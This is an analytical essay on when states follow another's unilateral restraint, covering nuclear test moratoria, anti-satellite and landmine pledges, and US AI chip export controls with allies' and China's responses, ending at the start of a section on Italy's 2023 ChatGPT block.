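Rivals have sometimes followed when a country stopped testing a weapon first, in some cases within days. This is surprising because the country that stops first may fall behind in an arms race, a more serious risk than the few extra arrivals Slovenia risked when it lifted its border checks before its neighbours did. The rival loses nothing from the other country's restraint and may even gain more by continuing to test, which would make restraint a strategic substitute and give the rival no reason to follow.

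### Osgood's reciprocal steps

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for one superpower to start. He thought that the United States and the Soviet Union were each waiting for the other to make concessions, and that one of them should take a small conciliatory step on its own. He called the method GRIT, short for graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes his rules, which amount to this procedure:

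1. Announce the step publicly before taking it, and invite the other side to respond in some form.
2. Carry it out, and keep it up for a considerable time even if no response comes.
3. Take bigger risks only as the other side reciprocates.
4. Vary the steps, using trade, science and culture as well as weapons, so that the opponent can't predict the next one.

A state following these rules would keep its first promise even if its adversary did not respond for months, but would not make a riskier one until it did. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* says each step should be small and reversible enough to keep the country safe, yet large enough to convince the adversary that something has changed.

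It is hard to satisfy both conditions, because a step that is easy to reverse is also easy to dismiss. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026) compares three Cold War initiatives and advises a state that wants a response to choose steps that require sacrifice and are difficult to reverse. Osgood moved the other way. *Just GRIT and Bear It* (Bidgood, 2021) notes that the 1980 version of his strategy put much more emphasis on protecting the first mover if the other side defects. It also relays an objection from Nicholas Wheeler, who studies trust between enemies, that a rival that has matched small steps may still cheat on larger ones because it has more to gain.

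In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and the Soviet response seemed to prove Osgood right. Five days later the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. The Soviet Union also refrained from atmospheric tests, and a treaty banning them followed that summer. But Kennedy's national security adviser later said that the president had planned nothing beyond the speech. The treaty also didn't ban underground tests, which both countries carried out for more than 25 years.

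The table compares this case with seven others.

| First step | First mover | Who followed | Did the main rivals follow? | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End to atmospheric nuclear tests, 1963 | United States | Soviet Union | Yes | Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 |
| Renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | United States | Soviet Union and others, by treaty | On paper | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 |
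| Halt to all nuclear tests, 1985 | Soviet Union | Nobody | No | None |
| Withdrawal of short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | United States | Soviet Union | Yes | None |
| Halt to all nuclear tests, 1991 | Soviet Union | France, United States | United States in 1992, China in 1996 | Test-ban treaty, 1996, not in force |
| Halt to landmine exports, 1992 | United States | Dozens of states | In part | Ottawa Convention, 1997 |
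| Halt to deploying medium-range missiles, 2019 | Russia | Nobody | No | None |
| End to destructive anti-satellite missile tests, 2022 | United States | 37 states by January 2025 | No | None |

### One Soviet offer, two American answers

Mikhail Gorbachev twice stopped Soviet nuclear testing without waiting for the United States to do the same. The first halt began on 6 August 1985. He renewed it several times, and it lasted about 19 months, while the United States carried out more than 20 tests. He ended the halt after an American test in February 1987.

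Bidgood and Revill give several reasons for the American refusal. The United States was building a new generation of nuclear forces, while Soviet modernisation had slowed. President Reagan told reporters that the Soviet Union had finished its tests, and that a mutual halt would prevent America from catching up. Some of his officials suspected that the halt was really aimed at his planned missile shield. Others remembered that Khrushchev had started a moratorium in 1958 and abruptly resumed testing three years later. Gorbachev also announced the halt publicly a day after telling Reagan, which made it look like propaganda.

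The clumsiness of Moscow's announcement probably mattered least. In December 1985 Reagan concluded that the United States would have to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons for its security, and a more tactful announcement would not have changed that.

The halt may still have done some good. American and Soviet experts began meeting to discuss testing in July 1986, the two countries measured each other's explosions in 1988, and in 1990 they ratified two older treaties that limited the size of tests. But in September 1984, almost a year before the halt, Reagan had proposed exchange visits to test sites, so some of this might have happened anyway. RAND's *Gorbachev and GRIT* raises the same doubt about Gorbachev's whole approach, namely whether arms control succeeded because of unilateral actions or in spite of them.

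On 5 October 1991 Gorbachev announced another halt to nuclear tests, this time for one year. According to the physicist Frank von Hippel, whom Bidgood and Revill cite, the halt prompted members of both American parties to introduce a bill suspending tests. President George H. W. Bush objected to the suspension, but on 2 October 1992, nine days after the last American test, he signed the spending bill that contained it. France had suspended its tests that April. Britain tested at the American site in Nevada, so it had to stop when the Americans did.

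In 1991 the measure and the Soviet leader were the same as in 1985, but the United States had largely finished its military build-up and the Soviet Union was falling apart. These changes happened at the same time, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

China kept testing until July 1996. France resumed testing in September 1995 and stopped for good the following January. By then diplomats were negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in September 1996. An approaching treaty gives governments a shared date to stop testing, but also a reason to finish their tests first.

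### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

Another quick response came in the autumn of 1991. On 27 September Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove similar weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert. He intended to do this whatever the Soviet Union did, but he listed the steps he hoped it would take. Gorbachev replied on 5 October with a similar list and some additions, such as taking 503 long-range missiles off alert. Bush announced a second round on 28 January 1992, and the new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, answered the next day.

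Gorbachev was clearly responding to Bush, but both men also had their own reasons to give up the weapons. A failed coup in Moscow that August had made US officials worry about who controlled Soviet warheads. Bush probably cared more about getting those warheads into central storage than about keeping his own deployed. The US Navy was already interested in taking nuclear missiles off its surface ships, and Bush's national security adviser privately called one of the cancelled missiles "a terrible program".

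The Soviet government was short of money, and one of its officials estimated that the cuts would save about 11 billion roubles. But when Gorbachev's advisers considered giving up nuclear bombers altogether, the defence minister, a former air force officer, rejected the idea.

Bush also handled the announcement better than Gorbachev had in 1985. Before the television address, an American diplomat briefed Gorbachev in person, and Bush then telephoned him.

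There is still no treaty limiting short-range nuclear weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2000) pointed out that the two sides never agreed on standards for carrying out the withdrawals. This let both sides act within days, but it left outsiders with few ways to check how far each had kept its word.

### Following on paper

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States. The country gave up little, because his advisers thought the weapons slow, unreliable and of little use for retaliation, and it kept its nuclear and chemical arsenals. The Soviet Union had insisted on a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons, but by August 1970 American diplomats saw signs that its position was changing. A year later the two governments submitted identical drafts of what became the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972.

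The United States destroyed its biological weapons stocks openly and invited the Soviet health minister to see a converted facility. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, and then secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme, which Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. A rival's promise to follow is weak evidence of restraint when nobody can check it, and the same would be true of some limits on AI development.

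A large nuclear test is much harder to hide, because seismometers around the world pick it up. Small tests are easier to hide and have become the main threat to the moratorium on nuclear testing.

### Is the halt in nuclear testing still holding?

Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reported that 179 states had ratified the test-ban treaty by September 2026, but that it was still not in force. To take effect, the treaty must be ratified by all 44 states it names, including the United States, which has signed but never ratified it. Euronews' *Трамп заявил, что США возобновят испытания ядерного оружия впервые за 30 лет* (2025) reported that Russia withdrew its own ratification in 2023 to match the US position, and said it would test only if Washington did so first.

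The halt has nevertheless lasted. North Korea carried out the last known nuclear test on 3 September 2017, and in January 2026 the world passed its longest period without one since 1945 (Lendon 2026, *Good news*). India and Pakistan have not tested since 1998, even though no treaty binds them and they have had repeated crises with each other.

On 30 October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. TRT World's *Russia and China alarmed by US resumption of nuclear testing* reported that China urged him to keep the American moratorium. On 5 November President Putin directed the Russian military to begin preparing for tests. Losey (2025) reported in *Experts* that specialists agreed other countries would follow a full American test and use the chance to catch up. The United States has carried out 1,030 tests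 and China 45, so China would probably learn more from a new round than the United States would.

In February 2026 an American official, Christopher Yeaw, said that the United States was prepared to match the low-yield tests it accuses China and Russia of conducting in secret. He cited a magnitude 2.75 tremor near China's old test site on 22 June 2020. China calls the accusation a lie. The test-ban treaty's monitoring body said it had detected nothing like a nuclear test, but it can only detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more (Tandon, 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*). If each state refrains from testing only as long as the others do, suspicion of cheating alone could end the halt.

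That had apparently not happened by early October 2026. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the latest American experiment, which used conventional explosives and aimed to improve detection of the muffled tests that China is alleged to be conducting.

### The anti-satellite pledge

On 18 April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which are launched from Earth and smash into a satellite. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022) reported that 16 destructive anti-satellite tests since 1968 had created more than 6,300 pieces of debris. A Russian test in November 2021 had added more than 1,800 trackable pieces and was a major reason for the American pledge.

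Canada made the same promise in May 2022. *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* (Sooi, 2023) reports that 37 states, including the United States, had made it by October 2023. Most of the states that joined in 2023 did so together, through a European Union pledge that June, so the rapid increase may not show a cascade. The Secure World Foundation's *Focus Issue* put the total at 38 in January 2025, only one more than 15 months earlier.

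Russia, China and India, the only other countries that have destroyed a satellite with such a missile, have not followed. When the UN General Assembly endorsed the pledge in December 2022 by 155 votes to 9, Russia and China voted against it and India was one of nine states that abstained. In an essay published with Bidgood and Revill's study in August 2026, Sarah Erickson found that the major space powers had still not reciprocated.

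The United States gave up little by making the pledge. The pledge formalised an implicit American policy in place since 2008, according to SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022). The country had not stated any intention since the Cold War to field a dedicated anti-satellite weapon, and the pledge's careful wording does not entirely rule out developing one, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2022). The pledge also does not forbid using such a weapon in a war. A Russian or Chinese planner could reasonably conclude that Washington had given up nothing it wanted. The United States also relies heavily on satellites, so it gains a great deal if others stop making debris.

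Opponents told the UN or Sooi's interviewers that they wanted a binding treaty first, that the pledge was too narrow, or that they distrusted American motives. Sooi found that geopolitics sometimes mattered more than the pledge's content. Tong Zhao, another contributor to Bidgood and Revill's study, suggests that the United States should let countries outside its rivalry with Russia and China take the lead, since those two may oppose a sensible measure simply because it is American.

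Many more states voted for the resolution than made the pledge. Some developing countries told Sooi that they lacked the technical and legal expertise to judge what the pledge would commit them to. Their caution suggests that some governments took the pledge seriously even though they had no missile to test.

### Landmines, from exports to a ban

In October 1992 the United States banned the export of anti-personnel mines for one year, and Congress later extended the ban. The law did not affect the American army's own stockpile.

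France announced a halt to its mine exports in February 1993. That December the UN General Assembly called on all states to stop exporting mines that endanger civilians, and within a few years dozens of states had halted exports. Russia's halt in 1994 and China's in 1996 covered only certain types of mine. An exporter that kept selling could have taken over the Americans' customers, but it would have gained little money because many mines sold for only a few dollars.

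The American law probably made it easier for other governments to act. But campaigners and the Red Cross were pressing them all at the same time, with evidence of civilians maimed in countries such as Cambodia and Angola, so the governments adopted matching policies partly because of this shared pressure.

Other states then went much further than the first mover. Belgium passed a comprehensive ban in 1995. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to sign a treaty in Ottawa in December 1997, before anyone had negotiated it. On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 states signed a convention that banned the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. The United States had sought an exception for Korea, failed to get it and did not sign. Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not sign either.

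More than 160 states eventually joined the mine ban convention, which went ahead without the major military powers. A small country that clears its minefields protects its own farmers and children even if Russia keeps its mines, whereas a limit on nuclear testing would mean little without the major powers.

### Why did five states leave in 2025?

That calculation changes for a country that fears a Russian invasion. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention. Finland's government said on 1 April that it would prepare to leave too. The three Baltic states gave formal notice in June, Finland in July and Poland in August. Withdrawal takes effect after six months, so all five were out by the end of February 2026.

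All five border Russia, which never joined the convention and has used mines on a large scale in Ukraine, which suggests that they were responding to a common shock. The Baltic states and Poland also announced in a joint statement that they intended to leave, so their departure was coordinated rather than a cascade. Finland acted separately, but its defence minister had raised the possibility of leaving in late 2024, months before the others' announcement.

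The timing, however, suggests that neighbours had some influence. Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022, but none of the five moved to leave until three years later, when they all did so within two weeks. Governments that abandon a humanitarian treaty together can share the criticism that one leaving alone would face. Allies that expect to defend the same front also have a practical reason to follow the same rules on mines.

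Norway also borders Russia, but it stayed in the convention and criticised Finland's decision to leave. So fear of Russia was not enough by itself to make a state leave, although Norway's short Arctic border is easier to defend and its government had hosted the final negotiations in 1997. Most likely, the war made the five states willing to leave, and knowing that others were leaving determined when they left.

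Ukraine told the UN in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention. It could not simply withdraw, because the convention delays any withdrawal by a country at war until the fighting ends. The rule is meant to keep states bound when they are most tempted to lay mines, but it also gives a government that fears a war a reason to leave before one starts.

### Did the followers give up anything they wanted?

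A sceptic would say that states follow when they have no use for the weapon. The anti-satellite pledge fits this view almost perfectly, since none of the states that followed had ever carried out the kind of test it rules out. The landmine treaty fits too, because some members left once they expected to need mines.

But Finland gave up a weapon it valued. It stayed out of the Ottawa Convention until 2012 because its army relied on mines, then joined and destroyed about a million of them. The American halt in nuclear testing also went beyond what was convenient. The 1992 law allowed up to 15 more tests before a final stop in 1996, but President Clinton extended the moratorium and held none of them. China accepted the test ban after conducting far fewer tests than its main rival had.

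Followers do sometimes make sacrifices, but the military sacrifice was modest in every case where a rival followed. A small sacrifice was not enough on its own. Russia and China rejected the anti-satellite pledge even though the weapon has limited military use. In 1991 it helped that the Soviet Union was less of a threat than in 1985. The superpowers were still enemies in 1963, but the Cuban Missile Crisis had just frightened them both.

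Being able to see whether others are complying seems to matter more for sustaining restraint than for starting it. Bush and Gorbachev withdrew weapons without agreeing on inspections, but suspicions about tests too small to detect now endanger a testing moratorium that has lasted for decades.

A rival's response also depends on whether it believes that the first mover has really stopped. In February 2019 Russia promised not to deploy ground-launched medium-range missiles until American ones appeared in the same regions. The United States had just announced that it would leave a treaty banning such missiles, accusing Russia of having already broken it. It did not match Russia's offer and showed no interest in discussing it until early 2022. Russia ended its moratorium in August 2025. Dmitry Stefanovich argues in Bidgood and Revill's study that the moratorium slowed the arms race in Europe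 somewhat, but he acknowledges that Russia may have been unable to build the missiles any faster.

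## Did other states follow the United States in controlling AI chips?

After the United States restricted exports of AI chips to China in October 2022, the Netherlands and Japan introduced their own export restrictions in 2023, and Taiwan and Malaysia took narrower steps in 2025. American officials had been urging most of them to act, so it is hard to tell how far any of them followed by choice. The United States was in a stronger position than Bush had been in 1991, when he withdrew nuclear weapons and could only hope that Gorbachev would do the same, because foreign chipmakers depend on American technology and American law can reach what they sell.

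### Few producers and physical goods

The American company Nvidia designs the most widely used AI chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the newest lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Governments can therefore restrict a large share of the world's AI computing by watching a few firms, whose products are physical and have to cross borders. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate that the inputs to a typical chip may cross borders 70 times or more before the chip reaches its buyer.

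Companies in the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan control steps in chip production that American companies can't easily replace, and no single government can watch them all. After the United States issued its October 2022 rules, an American official admitted that the rules "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

The rules covered the most powerful AI chips, some equipment for making them, and work by American citizens and companies for advanced Chinese chip factories. Nvidia responded by selling China slightly weaker chips, which the US Commerce Department considered nearly as good for training AI models. In October 2023 the department extended the rules to many of those chips and to more chipmaking equipment.

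The American withdrawal gave rival suppliers a business opportunity, much as India's rice ban did for Thailand. If an American toolmaker could no longer sell to a Chinese factory, a Dutch or Japanese toolmaker might get the order. If profit had been all that mattered, the American restriction would have been a strategic substitute, and the allies would have kept allowing sales.

### Why did the Netherlands and Japan act?

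In June 2023 the Netherlands issued a rule requiring export licences, from 1 September, for chipmaking equipment it had not previously controlled. Japan announced licence requirements for 23 types of equipment the same year. Both countries' controls were narrower than the American ones. According to CSIS, no US ally has restricted exports of advanced chips to China as a whole, with the partial exception of Taiwan.

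The Dutch government used a clause of EU law that lets member states restrict unlisted goods for reasons of public security. It had to cite such a reason to use the clause, so the stated reason is weak evidence of its motives. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan had reportedly agreed on equipment controls in January 2023. If so, the Dutch and Japanese governments were partly carrying out a bargain, and their controls were less of a cascade than the dates suggest.

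The United States had persuaded the Dutch before. During President Trump's first term, a Chinese customer ordered one of ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which contained too little American technology for the United States to block the sale. Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, and the Dutch saw an American intelligence assessment. The export licence lapsed and the machine never shipped, according to Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter. Sharing the intelligence assessment fits the information route, but a visit from the secretary of state of the Netherlands' main military ally is also pressure.

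Japan and the Netherlands both later added to their controls. In 2024 Japan added certain electron microscopes for inspecting chips and the technology for a newer kind of transistor. The Netherlands tightened its rules that September and again in April 2025, when it began requiring licences for some measuring and inspection equipment. Partner countries may also have influenced the United States, since it described the controls it issued in September 2024 as consistent with theirs.

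### How American rules reach a Dutch machine

The United States can apply its export rules to goods that have never been on its territory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), issued by the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, extended this power to more chipmaking machines. In simplified form, it works like this:

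1. The United States claims authority over certain foreign goods if they are the direct product of American technology or software, or if they come from a factory whose main equipment is.
2. Since December 2024 it has also claimed authority over listed types of chipmaking machine that contain a chip made with such equipment. American tools are so common in chip factories that exporters must presume any chip meets this test.
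3. The claim applies only to some sales, such as those to China or to particular Chinese companies.
4. The foreign manufacturer needs an American licence for those sales.
5. For the most advanced machines, the rule exempts exports from a list of countries and from any other country with equivalent controls, unless the exporter belongs to a company based in China or another embargoed country.

The list includes Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea or Taiwan. ASML has good reason to comply because it needs American parts, software and customers, even though American officials cannot seize a machine in a Dutch warehouse.

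The exemption gives allies an incentive to write their own rules. Suppose that, once American competitors have left, sales to China are worth 14 to the Netherlands and keeping the machines out of China is worth 6. The net benefit of restricting is then B = 6 − 14 = −8, so the Netherlands stays open.

Now suppose that American rules would block the sales anyway. The Netherlands then loses the 14 and gains the 6 whatever it does, and it can decide only who issues the licences. If it values running its own licensing at 1, then B = 1 and it restricts. It would do the same even if it saw no danger in selling to China, so we can infer little from its decision about its view of security.

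In September 2024, ASML told its shareholders that two of its older machines, which already needed American export licences, would need Dutch ones instead. This gave the Dutch government control of the licensing decision without necessarily stopping any sale that the United States would have allowed.

A government might still prefer to let the United States block exports, because China threatens countries that impose their own restrictions. The Chinese ambassador to the Netherlands warned that his country "won't just swallow this". The Dutch wrote their own rules anyway, which suggests that they cared a good deal about security, relations with the United States, or control over licensing.

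### Taiwan and Malaysia

In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC, two leading Chinese chip companies, to its list of buyers that exporters need a licence to supply. Taiwan has its own reasons to limit Chinese military technology, since China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. American rules had already restricted TSMC's business with Huawei since 2020, so Taiwan probably lost little business by listing them.

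Malaysia's case looks more like coercion. On 14 July 2025 it began requiring a permit to export or ship onwards high-performance AI chips of American origin. American officials had asked it to track where Nvidia's chips went, and news reports earlier that month had described a draft American rule that would restrict sales to Malaysia and Thailand. Malaysia makes none of these chips, so it was in effect helping to enforce American restrictions.

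This cooperation did not win Malaysia an exemption. On 19 November 2026 the United States introduced licence requirements for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same rule requires a licence for chips going to any data centre abroad that provides Chinese companies with computing power equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

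Those countries had become important because the controls deflected business to them. Since 2022, data centres in Southeast Asia have increasingly rented computing power to Chinese customers who could not import the chips, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. In earlier cascades, countries receiving deflected people or steel wanted to keep them out. Here the host country earns money from the deflected business, so the pressure to restrict has to come from the first mover, the United States. The new rule provides for such pressure, as the Commerce Department says it may use import restrictions and blacklisting against countries that tolerate evasion.

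That same November, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A disclosure requirement falls well short of a restriction.

### Did allies loosen when the United States did?

If allies followed only because of the United States, they should have relaxed their controls when it relaxed its own. American policy has changed often enough to provide a test:

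- January 2025: President Biden's administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with countries in different tiers, and controlled some model weights.
- April 2025: President Trump's administration required a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China.
- May 2025: The Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, after protests from industry and allied governments.
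- July 2025: Nvidia said that the government would let it sell the H20 to China again.
- December 2025: Trump said that Nvidia could also sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much more powerful chip.
- January 2026: The Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for the H200 and similar chips, and began judging each application separately.
- November 2026: The department formally repealed the diffusion rule while adding the new limits on data centres and on the five countries.

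The diffusion rule provides little evidence about whether cascades of restrictions are stable, because allies had not copied it and so had nothing to repeal when the United States dropped it. Many of them had protested because they were subject to the rule.

The H200 decision is a somewhat better test. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed Nvidia to ship up to half as many H200s to China as it shipped to customers in the United States, and required an independent American laboratory to test samples first. Despite these limits, the decision relaxed American controls, and neither the Netherlands nor Japan is known to have loosened its own in response.

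But the Dutch and Japanese controls apply to chipmaking machines, and the United States kept its own restrictions on those. The followers' controls have persisted, but nobody can tell whether they would survive a full American reversal. The same problem arises with Sweden, which dropped its identity checks in 2017 but kept its border controls.

Some politicians objected to following the United States when its own policy was inconsistent. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch lawmaker, complained that the United States wanted to stop European sales of chipmaking machines to China while letting American firms sell AI chips there. "It's not right, it doesn't make any sense," he said, according to Freedom Bunker's *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026). The London think tank Chatham House argues in *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026)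 that changes in American policy have made it hard for firms in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan, and that allies should avoid relying too heavily on technology the United States controls.

A European minister has little reason to give up sales for a policy that Trump might undo at his next meeting with Xi Jinping, the Chinese president. Inconsistency particularly hurts a first mover that wants others to bear costs for years. It does less harm to a first mover that relies on coercion, as long as others believe that it will carry out its threats.

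### The MATCH Act

A bipartisan group of senators introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026 to make the pressure on allies automatic. It would give the government 150 days, with a possible extension of up to 90, to negotiate comparable controls with countries that make chipmaking equipment. If the negotiations failed and further delay would harm American security, the Commerce Department would have to restrict those countries' products itself.

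The bill covers more of ASML's machines than Dutch law does. It would also require licences for repairs, software updates and other services at certain Chinese factories, and the department would normally refuse those licences, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026). The restriction on repairs matters because the machines China already owns need regular maintenance. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1% in 2025.

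The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the bill by 36 votes to 8 in April. The bill had not become law by late November, but its sponsors expected to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

The Dutch government had been lobbying against the bill for months. On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the bill went "way too far" and that he would ask the American government not to enforce it if it passed (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). Ten Dutch lawmakers wanted the European Commission to publicly reject the bill's reach into other countries (Xinhua, 2026, *Roundup*). Germany and the EU had also objected.

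The dispute is good evidence that the Netherlands does not simply copy the controls the United States wants. If it always gave in, Congress would not have such a gap to close. But the Netherlands has not threatened to drop its existing controls either, which would be the obvious move if it thought them useless. It probably sees some danger in selling China the best machines, but less danger than American lawmakers do in selling and repairing the older ones.

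### China restricts in return

China, the target of the American controls, responded with export restrictions of its own. In July 2023, days after the Netherlands published its new rules, China announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. On 3 December 2024, the day after the United States expanded its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, China banned exports of both metals to the United States, along with antimony and some very hard materials. It also tightened its checks on graphite exports.

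China has great power over the supply of some of these materials. It produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). It produces only 36% of the world's mined antimony, so antimony buyers have more alternatives.

Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) describes a second set of restrictions. In April 2025, China introduced controls on certain rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, and it greatly expanded them that October. The April controls followed Trump's new tariffs, so they were not simply a response to the chip rules.

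Trump and Xi agreed a truce in South Korea at the end of October 2025. China suspended the October controls and the ban on selling minerals to the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for one year its rule extending American restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted Chinese firms. China's restrictions had thus helped persuade the United States, which had restricted first, to retreat more quickly than any ally's complaint about chip controls had.

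In November 2026 China extended its suspensions, but only until 10 January 2027 for the October controls and 27 January for the minerals ban. It did so even though its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said that the new American rule on data centres broke the two leaders' understanding. China also kept a ban on supplying the American military with dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser, an analyst at the German Marshall Fund, pointed out that exporters still needed licences for the minerals in general.

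China can lift or restore the suspended measures as part of a bargain, much as Spain ended its border checks on Italians when Italy ended its own checks. The general licensing system is likely to be more stable because it gives China permanent leverage and information about foreign buyers. National security does not explain why the ban on American buyers stops and starts with trade talks, although Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese government institute, told the state-run newspaper Global Times that the controls mainly serve that purpose.

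China also copied American methods. It has passed at least five economic security laws since 2020, and in October 2024 it issued rules for a list of restricted foreign buyers much like the American one. CSIS found that China now has broader legal powers of this kind than America's allies do. Chinese officials seem to have learned from seeing firsthand how much the American tools could do.

### Beijing limits the chips too

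When the United States allowed H200 sales to China, China controlled imports of the chips through its own licences. In July 2026 an American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived. The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, two large technology companies, came that August under these licences. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), the companies had to keep most of the chips they were allowed to buy outside mainland China.

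About 600,000 H200 chips were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200 and related chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, then announced on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

China's entry restriction limited the flow of American chips into China, as did the American export restriction it had long opposed. China wanted its companies to buy domestic chips, and its own producers would lose customers if American chips returned. The original American controls may have made this policy more attractive by showing China how risky it was to depend on a foreign supplier. If so, lifting the export restriction could not undo that effect, because the next president could restore it.

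### Did the controls speed up Chinese AI?

Critics argue that the controls gave China a reason to develop replacements. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says further restrictions would give China a reason to develop its own lithography machines too, though ASML would also lose sales. The American government reported in 2024 that China was funding domestic toolmakers and research in response to the controls. But it noted that China had wanted a self-sufficient chip industry for decades, so some of this spending would have happened anyway.

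Chinese chips have since gained much of the Chinese market, partly because China limited imports of the H200. This gain therefore does not show how well they would compete if customers could choose freely.

DeepSeek is the best-known example of Chinese success under the controls. Its R1 model surprised investors in January 2025, and Chatham House cites the company as evidence that better algorithms can make up for weaker hardware. But DeepSeek trained R1 on Nvidia's H800, an American chip that the United States did not restrict until October 2023. R1 is therefore good evidence that Chinese engineers used limited hardware well, but it provides no evidence that Chinese chips had replaced American ones.

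In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) looked for a broader effect on openness. They suggested that Chinese developers who feared losing access to foreign technology would turn to open-weight models, which they could run and modify themselves. To test this, they counted forks on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A fork is a copy of a project that a developer makes to use or change it.

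Around major American policy events, forks of Chinese language-model projects rose by an average of 0.143 per project per week. Forks of American projects rose by 0.012. The difference is

0.143 − 0.012 = 0.131

or about 13 extra forks a week for every 100 projects. The gap was widest around export controls that directly limited access to computing power. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research also shifted towards methods that need less computing power, such as compressing models.

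The comparison with American projects removes trends that affected both countries equally, but not those specific to China. ChatGPT appeared less than eight weeks after the October 2022 rules, and Chinese developers could not officially use it, which gave them a separate reason to work on open models. Chinese government plans had also promoted open-source software for years. Jin and colleagues describe their result as an association. Forks also measure developers' interest in a project, not whether the project produced better AI.

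A stronger test of substitution would compare Chinese progress in equipment that the United States restricted with progress in similar equipment that it did not. The results for AI models would still be hard to interpret, because Chinese developers continue to have access to foreign computing power. Some have reportedly obtained chips despite the controls, and others rent them legally abroad. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026.

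## Do other states follow when one restricts an AI model?

No European government copied Italy when it blocked ChatGPT in 2023. In June 2026 the United States cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's best models. The closest any other state has come to following is a Chinese draft that was apparently still not law in early December.

A government can restrict a model with a letter to one company, which is much easier than watching chips cross borders. But restrictions on models hardly spread through rising prices or diverted trade, as restrictions on goods can. When India restricts rice exports, other countries have less to eat, whereas a developer can serve another customer or publish another copy of a model at little cost, so no price spiral starts. Restricting a model also diverts little to other countries. Steel turned away from America may end up in Europe, but blocking ChatGPT in Italy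 does not divert its use to France. A state that follows is therefore probably reacting to information, to the example itself or to a rival.

### Italy and ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier a fault had shown some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations and, in some cases, their payment details. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training its model on personal data, that the chatbot made false statements about real people, and that it did not check users' ages. OpenAI could not offer ChatGPT to people in Italy without processing their data, so it switched the service off there.

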